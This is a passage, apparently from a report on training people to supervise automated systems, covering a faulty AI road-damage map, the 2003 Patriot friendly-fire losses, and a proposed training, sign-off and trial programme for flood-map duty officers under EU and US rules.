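So at least 86% of the marked length was undamaged. If CLARKE had marked roads at random, about 5% of the marked length would have been damaged, so its marks may have been little or no better than chance. The researchers did not calculate how many marks were right, because the map was so obviously wrong, and they concluded that the road component was not ready for use.

One main cause was the same kind of misalignment that had affected the building labels. CLARKE takes road positions from a public map, and where these were slightly off, it assessed the ground beside the road instead. It also wrongly labelled shadows and dark tar as damage.

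### What to do with a bad map

A manager who received this road map should have known to judge the map as a whole before judging any single road. On one of the nine maps, CLARKE marked nearly 80% of the road length as totally damaged, although no storm had struck there. She could compare the map with what she already knew, including where patrols were driving and what callers were reporting. If half the roads in a busy town are red but traffic is moving normally, she should stop relying on the road labels altogether.

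This comparison catches only the worst maps. On a map covering 17 km of road in Missouri, CLARKE marked about 16% as damaged, which would look believable after a tornado. To catch an error like that, she needs to look at the photograph under the labels and check whether the coloured lines follow the roads and whether the red stretches coincide with shadows, trees or dark tar.

If the map fails these checks, she should treat every road on it as unassessed. A red line would then be a poor reason to send an ambulance on a long detour, and she could not assume that a green road is open. But even a small chance of a blocked road may justify a simple precaution, such as radioing a patrol before the ambulance leaves.

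Trainees should not learn from the exercise that red roads are always false alarms. Suppose a hurricane damages 30% of the road length, and CLARKE marks all of the damaged length and 32% of the undamaged length. The 32% is the false-alarm rate in the exercise if CLARKE missed no damage there. About 57% of the marked length would then be damaged. Trainees therefore need maps of real disasters as well as of undamaged towns.

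A manager at CURSE would have had trouble finding anyone to ask. Manzini and colleagues report that the drone teams, the data manager and the emergency managers usually had no direct contact. The data manager knew nothing about the flights, and the emergency managers collected finished products from a shared store and expected them to be correct. The earlier course had covered whom to contact to request CLARKE, but during an event a manager also needs to know whom to contact to question one of its labels. Putting a name and telephone number on every map would be an easy first step.

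Better contact would also help the other groups. Drone teams can reduce shadows by flying around midday or under cloud, but they have little reason to do so unless someone tells them that shadows spoiled the last map.

Participants in the exercise said they were satisfied with CLARKE's outputs, although its developers thought the road labels were unfit for use. It isn't clear how many participants had looked closely at the roads.

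Managers may soon have to catch more errors themselves. Sending the images to the data manager took about an hour, while the model processed them in three and a half minutes, so the researchers want to run CLARKE on computers in the field. This would remove most of the wait but could also remove the expert who checks the results. The researchers recognise this conflict and still think expert oversight is essential. They have also changed the building model since 2024, so what the first trainees learned about the direction of its errors may no longer be true.

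### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, is an older case. It classified objects on radar using rules written by engineers rather than modern AI that learns from data. But its crews also had to decide quickly whether to act on an automated judgement, and mistakes had much worse consequences.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The task force that investigated had a wide remit, which included training (Defense Science Board, *DSB Newsletter*, 2005). Its full report is classified, but the Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary.

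The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But the task force also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
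- Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defence systems, so a crew could be largely alone with its own radar.
- Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had been trained to trust the software.

The investigators warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Their findings support the claim that all three problems existed, but do not show precisely how much each contributed.

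They also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, compared with nine missile engagements. Two of the Patriot batteries' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, even though the batteries shot down a coalition aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000. As with the flagged buildings after an earthquake, a crew can't judge a particular alarm from how rarely the system makes a mistake overall.

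### An order that meant more than the officer intended

The loss of the F-18 shows how a crew can fire without anyone clearly deciding to. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

After the loss of the Tornado, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything was fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. One launcher fired, and with no ballistic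 missile there to intercept, its missile hit the F-18.

According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know what the order would do in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. So this was partly a failure of system knowledge, which a decision-focused course should also cover. The standby arrangement was also new, and crews needed to practise with it before they could rely on it as a safeguard.

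### Hawley's argument about training

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents at the request of an Army general. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue that crews had learned to carry out routines but not to judge when the system might be wrong.

Hawley and colleagues quote an Army board of inquiry that had already criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and the Defense Science Board had found that operators were trained to trust the software. This description of the training is therefore well supported. Hawley also argues that the training contributed to the losses and that crews need much more expertise. This is an informed expert argument, but nobody tested it by comparing crews with different training.

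His reasoning starts from the difference between a drill, such as setting up a Patriot battery, and an air battle. The drill follows a fixed sequence, so an instructor can check each step. In an air battle, the crew has to choose what to do next from what it sees, and a trainee could pass a test on every separate task without understanding the battle as a whole. Hawley and colleagues also observed that much of the practice in units was unsupervised. They recommend practice with a coach who explains why each decision was good or bad, and training in situations where the automation is known to be unreliable.

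The Defense Science Board recommended including surprises in crew training. Hawley and colleagues agree, but warn against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the scenarios, because an unusual event becomes routine once trainees have practised it several times. Trainees need to treat each event as one example of a wider class of failures, some of which nobody has seen yet.

Hawley and colleagues also compared how long people trained before they qualified.

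| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The American Patriot figures are estimates, based on conversations with experts, of the minimum time needed to qualify. More than half of the enlisted operators' initial course covered maintenance. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length, and they give no figures on whether Israeli crews make fewer mistakes. The comparison therefore shows that American training was short but does not establish that this caused the losses.

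Even a crew with excellent judgement needs information to check a system's output against. The child-protection staff in Allegheny County could catch a faulty score because they could open the family's file. A Patriot crew with a poor identification system and weak links to other units had much less to go on. Better training might have achieved little without better information, whereas better equipment might have saved the aircraft on its own.

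The Army board that investigated the F-18 engagement concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort it after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says the crews did what they had been trained to do. But if the evidence became clear only afterwards, it is harder to argue that better-trained people would have acted on it in time. The case for training is stronger if the board was right about the evidence, even if Hawley was right that the reprimand was unfair.

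Hawley had warned of the risks of automation in air defence before the event, in a paper he drafted in 1992. He writes that a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. His explanation is therefore better evidence than one devised afterwards, although this history comes from his own account. By 2017 he had become less confident that training could solve the problem. People are very poor at watching a reliable system for long periods and then intervening suddenly, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be.

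### Why the losses do not measure the effect of training

The 2003 reports do not compare crews who had trained in different ways. Crews with the same general kind of training shot down two friendly aircraft and successfully engaged nine missiles, and investigators looked most closely at the events that went wrong. A useful comparison over time is also impossible, because the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own after the second loss, and the batteries did not fire again during the campaign.

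The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to query the system to check its classifications. But Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred during later tests of Patriot software, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not practised. This fits his warning about turning surprises into drills. He gives no figures for how often this happened or how crews had performed before the changes, so the new training may have helped somewhat or not at all. Such tests could help show whether it worked, because the testers know which tracks are false and could compare crews who had trained in different ways.

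## Designing a programme from classroom to independent work

An emergency operations centre can build practice cases from past floods so that, like Patriot's testers, it knows the right answers. A fictional county has ten duty officers and software that turns satellite and drone images into flood maps. Each map labels stretches of road "flooded" or "passable", and the officers use the labels to route ambulances and decide which roads to close. During a flood, an officer sees about ten labels a shift that are relevant to one of her decisions, and 5% of the labels are wrong.

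| | Classroom | Simulated cases | Coached live events | Independent work with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One day | Five half-days in a month | Six shifts | Indefinite |
| Aim | Know the decisions, deadlines, thresholds and checks | Tell right labels from wrong ones against the clock | Do the same amid real calls and interruptions | Keep the skill as the software changes |
| Activities | Apply the county's decision rules to old cases; explain how a label could be wrong | 60 labels with 20 wrong, then 100 with 5 wrong, then a test | Briefing, live decisions, debrief | Normal shifts, monthly review, quarterly refresher |
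| Coach's role | Teach | Explain experts' reasons; stay silent during the test | Prompt or take over if necessary, and fade the help | Review a sample of decisions; return if results worsen |
| Record | Written answers to ten short cases | First judgement, label, checks, decision, ground truth | The same, plus every prompt | The same for a sample that includes overridden labels |
| Condition for moving on | Names the decision, deadline and a useful check in 8 of 10 cases | Passes the test | Two shifts in a row with no takeover and every feasible, useful check made without a prompt | Stays signed off by passing again each year and after major updates |

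In a typical simulated case, it is 6.40 am and an ambulance needs a route by 6.43. The trainee sees river gauge readings and a summary of recent calls, and writes down which way she would send the ambulance. Then the map appears, with Mill Lane labelled "passable". She has time for one check, such as radioing a patrol or looking up when the satellite took the image. After she decides, the instructor tells her what the road was like at 6.43.

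The first 60 cases contain far more errors than a real shift. The next 100 contain errors at the real rate, so that the operator doesn't come to expect too many. In some cases, the map should arrive late or not at all.

### Why live coaching alone is not enough

At ten labels a shift, an officer meets a wrong one about every other shift. Meeting 20 takes, on average,

20 / (10 × 0.05) = 40 shifts

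and she would have to work about 55 to be 95% sure of meeting that many. If floods give each officer 15 shifts a year, 40 shifts take more than two and a half years, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then. In six coached shifts she will meet about three wrong labels, and there is a 5% chance that she will meet none. The coach may not recognise them as wrong at the time, either.

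The simulated month contains 55 wrong labels, including 30 in the test, as many as an operator would meet in about 110 shifts. The best source of wrong labels is the software's own mistakes on past floods, rather than errors a trainer invents. The set needs both dry roads labelled "flooded" and flooded roads labelled "passable".

Simulation can't replace the live phase. An officer who always radios a patrol in the training room may stop doing so when three people are talking to her at once. The coach watches whether she still makes this check.

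### Which choices rest on evidence

Researchers have tested parts of this programme separately, often in other kinds of work, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Practice with feedback on right and wrong outputs | Mixed evidence: similar lessons helped people judge road images but not answer multiple-choice questions |
| Showing trainees experts' reasons | Evidence that it brings trainees closer to the experts, but not that they do the job better |
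| Teaching checks that don't depend on the software | Indirect evidence from child-protection staff, who could look up the family's file when a score was faulty |
| A coach during live events | Evidence from resuscitation and childbirth, where coaching changed behaviour; none from AI maps |
| Assessing officers without the coach | Good evidence that people do less of what they were taught when the coach is absent |
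| Fading the coach's help | Judgement |
| A second set of cases at the real error rate | Arithmetic, plus a judgement that trainees will adjust |
| Six coached shifts, the pass marks, quarterly refreshers | Judgement |

A county shouldn't be embarrassed by the last row, but it should write down that these numbers are guesses and change them when its records support better ones. Similarly, the EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes as they work, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

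### Planting errors in live work

Airports give security screeners extra practice on the job. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called *threat image projection*. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the machine then shows her whether she caught or missed the inserted item. It also records her answer, so the airport can calculate her detection rate.

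The technique addresses a problem that the county shares. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one, and people are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, partly because they become readier to answer "nothing there". Inserted images make targets more common and provide feedback that the job otherwise lacks. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. QinetiQ says the technique also improves motivation and vigilance, but it supplies the service, so this claim needs independent evidence.

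Threat image projection is a good precedent for measuring people at work, but it is weaker evidence about calibrated use of AI, because the screener searches the image herself rather than judging an AI's advice about it. It is also hard to show that catching more fictional bombs leads to catching more real ones, because real ones are so rare.

The airport can safely test screeners with false images because the bag stays on the belt and nobody outside the checkpoint acts on the image. If the screener stops the bag, the machine identifies the image as a test within seconds, and the passenger loses almost no time. But if the county put a false "flooded" label on its map during a real flood, a dispatcher might divert an ambulance before anyone could correct the label, and the police might close the road. A false "passable" label could be fatal. Officers who knew about the practice might also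 dismiss a true warning as another test.

Planting errors in live work therefore seems acceptable only if the organisation can reveal the error before anyone acts on it, only the operator being tested can see it, and the time it takes doesn't matter. A hospital could meet these conditions by adding an old scan with wrong AI advice to a radiologist's routine reading list, if the software reveals the test before a report goes out. A false cardiac arrest alert during a real 911 call would not meet them, because it would use up seconds the caller needs. In air defence, a false track can lead to an aircraft being shot down when the launchers are live, as happened to the F-18 over Iraq.

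The county should plant errors only on a separate training screen during quiet shifts, never on the map officers use in a flood. It also has to tell officers the real error rate, because adding one wrong label to every ten real ones would raise the share of errors they see from 5% to about 14%.

### Signing an officer off

*Signing off* an officer means letting her work without a coach. Suppose the test has ten wrong labels and she catches nine, meaning that she makes whatever checks she has time for and then doesn't act on them. Her score is 90%, but ten cases are too few to tell what share she would catch in the long run.

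| Wrong labels caught | 95% interval for her long-run rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 27 of 30 | 73% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

If a test has ten wrong labels and a pass mark of nine, an officer who catches only 70% of errors has a 15% chance of passing, while one who catches 90% has a 26% chance of failing. With 30 wrong labels and a pass mark of 25, those chances fall to about 8% and 7%. Allowing three attempts at the longer test raises the weaker officer's chance of passing at least once to about 21%, so the county should require more practice between attempts and use new cases each time.

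An officer who rejected every label would catch all 30 errors, so the test also needs correct labels. The county's test includes 60 of these, and officers must follow at least 57. At three minutes per case, the 90 cases take four and a half hours.

Those pass marks may be too lenient when only 5% of labels are wrong. In 1,000 labels on real shifts, an officer who performed exactly at the pass marks would correct about 42 of the 50 errors and wrongly override about 48 of the 950 right labels. That would leave about 56 errors, more than the 50 in the map's own labels. The county can accept this if following a wrong label does more harm than overriding a right one, as is often the case when the first means driving into floodwater and the second means taking a detour. If the two are equally harmful, the pass mark for right labels should be at least 58, which would reduce the wrong overrides to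 about 32.

The test probably overstates how many errors she will catch at work. A third of its labels are wrong, which keeps her alert, and the airport research suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The coached shifts contain only about three errors, too few to estimate how many she will catch, but they do show whether she makes useful checks without being told to. Sign-off should therefore depend on both the test and the coach's log. Someone other than her coach should make the decision, since he may be reluctant to fail his own trainee.

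### When the truth arrives late

In a simulation, the instructor knows at once whether a label was right. After a real flood, the county has to work this out from crew reports, gauge readings and photographs. It has to check the conditions at the time the label applied to, because a road that was dry at noon may have been under water at 7 am.

The county can record each label as confirmed right, confirmed wrong or unknown, and update the record a week and a month after the event. It should not drop the unknown cases. Suppose officers overrode 40 "flooded" labels and sent crews down those roads. Ten crews reported a dry road, and the other 30 moved on to another job or filed no report. From the ten reports alone, the officers seem to have been right every time, but crews who got through easily may have been the most likely to report. If investigators check 12 of the other 30 roads at random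 and find that 6 were flooded, the best estimate is that about 15 of the 30 were flooded, and that officers were right to override only about 25 of the 40 labels.

Reviewers also need to score the decision separately from its outcome. Suppose the map labels a bridge "passable", the gauge upstream is steady, and a patrol reported the bridge clear ten minutes ago. The officer sends an ambulance across because the detour would take an extra 20 minutes, but a culvert bursts and the ambulance has to turn back. Her decision was still good, given what she knew. A colleague who sent a crew down a wooded road without verifying an old image made a bad decision, even though the crew got through safely.

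To judge this fairly, two reviewers should score the decision before they learn what happened. They need the log, with the time of each message, so they see only what the officer could have known. They can ask whether she identified the deadline, made a check that could have changed her mind, and acted on the result. The Army board and Hawley disagreed about whether the evidence before the F-18 was lost should have stopped the engagement. A review of this kind would have made their disagreement easier to settle.

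Outcomes still matter, because if ambulances keep meeting floodwater after decisions that reviewers approved, then probably either the county's rules are wrong or the map is less accurate than the county believes. Officers may also learn to write logs that please reviewers, so reviewers should compare some entries with recordings.

### Updates, refreshers and unaided skill

A more accurate map can lead to worse decisions if its errors are in new places. Suppose the old version gets 50 labels in 1,000 wrong, 40 of them under trees. Officers have learned to check wooded roads, so they catch 90% of the errors there but only 20% elsewhere. They miss 12 errors in total. The new version gets only 30 labels wrong, but 20 are at bridges and 10 are under trees. If the officers check the same way as before, they miss 17.

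Before installing an update, the county should run both versions on the same past floods and look at which labels change. If the new version makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds, a short note to officers may be enough. If it makes a new kind of mistake, officers need new practice cases and another test before they use it alone. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates so that the county can do this.

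The quarterly refresher also includes cases with the map switched off, because officers will have to work without it when clouds or a failed connection make it unavailable. The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is a reason to check whether officers' unaided skill is deteriorating, but not yet a reason to assume it is. Wang and Baiocchi cite the study as a source of concern, but call the evidence for such deskilling "nascent" and say it is still an open question how to measure it rigorously.

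The county would struggle to detect even a sizeable decline quickly. If each of the ten officers judges 20 cases without the map every quarter and gets about 80% right, a change between two quarters would have to be at least about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The county should combine a year's results before drawing conclusions, and keep the cases equally difficult.

### Too few coaches

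Coaching ten officers for six 12-hour shifts each takes 720 hours. The county may have only two people good enough to coach, and it can least spare them during a flood.

It can reduce the load by having the coach attend only the three hours after each new map arrives, when officers make most of the decisions that depend on it. That cuts the total to 180 hours. Trainees can do most of the simulated cases without the coach if they can read the experts' recorded reasons, as in ShadowBox. Neighbouring counties could share coaches by video link, as long as someone in the room has authority to take over.

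Cutting the test would save little of a coach's time and lose most of the evidence about errors. If a winter passes without a flood, an officer can finish the coached phase in a full-scale exercise, but she should have an experienced colleague on call during her first real event.

### What the law requires

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on such a programme. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. In the Act, "operator" means a company or public body, such as the supplier or the centre, and the centre is a "deployer". The table also includes the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which has its own training rules.

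| Provision | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Applies since 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I |
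| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Military departments must certify that operators are trained, and must review the training periodically | 25 January 2023 |

Article 4 now imposes a weak duty. It used to require organisations to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but the new text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge that let people use AI in an informed way and understand its risks and possible harms (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A half-day on how the map works could plausibly satisfy Article 4.

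Article 26 requires more, but only for high-risk systems. Annex III's list of these includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A map that ranks streets for rescue is probably on that list, but one that only shows water may not be, so a centre in the EU should get legal advice about its own system. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, which is another reason to keep track of updates. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

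The Commission may limit Article 14 of the AI Act for AI in products covered by Annex I where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The American directive covers weapon systems, so it would not apply to a flood map, but its training duties are more specific than the EU's. Operators must learn a system's capabilities and the tactics for using it, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Training must also help operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it. Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify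 that the training achieves this, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that check for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend a base against sudden missile attack are exempt from the senior review, but their operators still need certification.

This text may be replaced. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in September, so a military trainer should check for a newer edition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions. These definitions determine which crews the training duties cover.

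The operator's job may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. Crews would then need practice at stopping a system in time. Hawley found with Patriot that this is harder than deciding whether to start it.

None of these provisions specifies how many wrong outputs a trainee must encounter or catch, so a centre could comply with all of them and still not know whether its officers can recognise a bad map.

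### Testing whether the programme works

Ten officers are too few for a useful trial, so the county should join with others that use the same software. Since there aren't enough coaches to train everyone at once, the counties can draw lots to decide who goes first. Officers still waiting receive the supplier's usual course and form the comparison group.

Every three months, everyone takes the same test of 60 labels, 20 of which are wrong. Comparing trained and untrained officers in the same quarter removes the effect of a wet season or general experience with the map. The organisers should withhold the answers until the trial ends, because feedback would also train the untrained officers.

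Suppose untrained officers catch 50% of wrong labels and the counties want to detect a rise to 65%. If decisions were independent, each group would need about 170 decisions on wrong labels for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. But decisions by the same officer are correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 480 such decisions, from 25 officers. Officers in the same room also copy each other's habits, so it is safer to randomise whole counties than individual officers, though this requires still more people.

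A trial should also measure what changes as officers get used to the map. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects for this purpose, which the table illustrates with invented results.

| Officer's history | Map available in this test? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the map | No | 70% |
| Never used the map | Yes | 80% |
| Used it for six months | Yes | 76% |
| Used it for six months | No | 66% |

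The *immediate effect* is the gain from using the map for the first time, 80 − 70 = +10 points. The habituation effect is 76 − 80 = −4 points. Adding the two gives the *global effect*, the +6 points by which regular users with the map outperform people who have never had it. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points, so regular users have become worse at working without the map.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest different remedies for different patterns. If a tool becomes less helpful over time, as here, regular refreshers may be worthwhile, or the organisation could show the tool's advice only where people benefit most. If a tool does harm at first and people then improve, they should get through that early period in realistic training before they make real decisions. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out whether a declining benefit comes from overreliance or from ignoring the tool.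 The counties could also check this directly by comparing the rates for right and wrong labels over time.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to gain or lose it at staggered times. Four quarterly periods give eight schedules, each needing at least one officer and preferably many more. Withholding the map from officers in a real flood could be dangerous, so the counties should vary access only in exercises, with officers who have not yet used it in live work.

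A simpler design shows or hides the map at random for each decision, much as the Copenhagen trial did with cardiac arrest alerts. This design can give the wrong answer when people's performance changes with exposure. Suppose officers in the example see the map for half their decisions, and that this halves both the habituation and the loss of skill. After six months, they would be right 78% of the time with the map and 68% without it. The trial would show a gain of 10 points, although giving everyone the map all the time would raise accuracy by only 6.

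The stepped double wedge avoids this bias but needs more people to estimate the global effect with the same precision. Wang and Baiocchi say that where officers are scarce, trialists may prefer to give each person the tool for the whole trial or not at all. Their method also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change, so the counties would have to keep the same software version throughout the trial or analyse the periods before and after an update separately.

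The same counties could test refreshers with little extra work. Six months after sign-off, they could give a refresher to a randomly chosen half of the officers, then compare both halves on the next two tests. This would measure the effect of refreshers, one of the things the programme currently guesses at.
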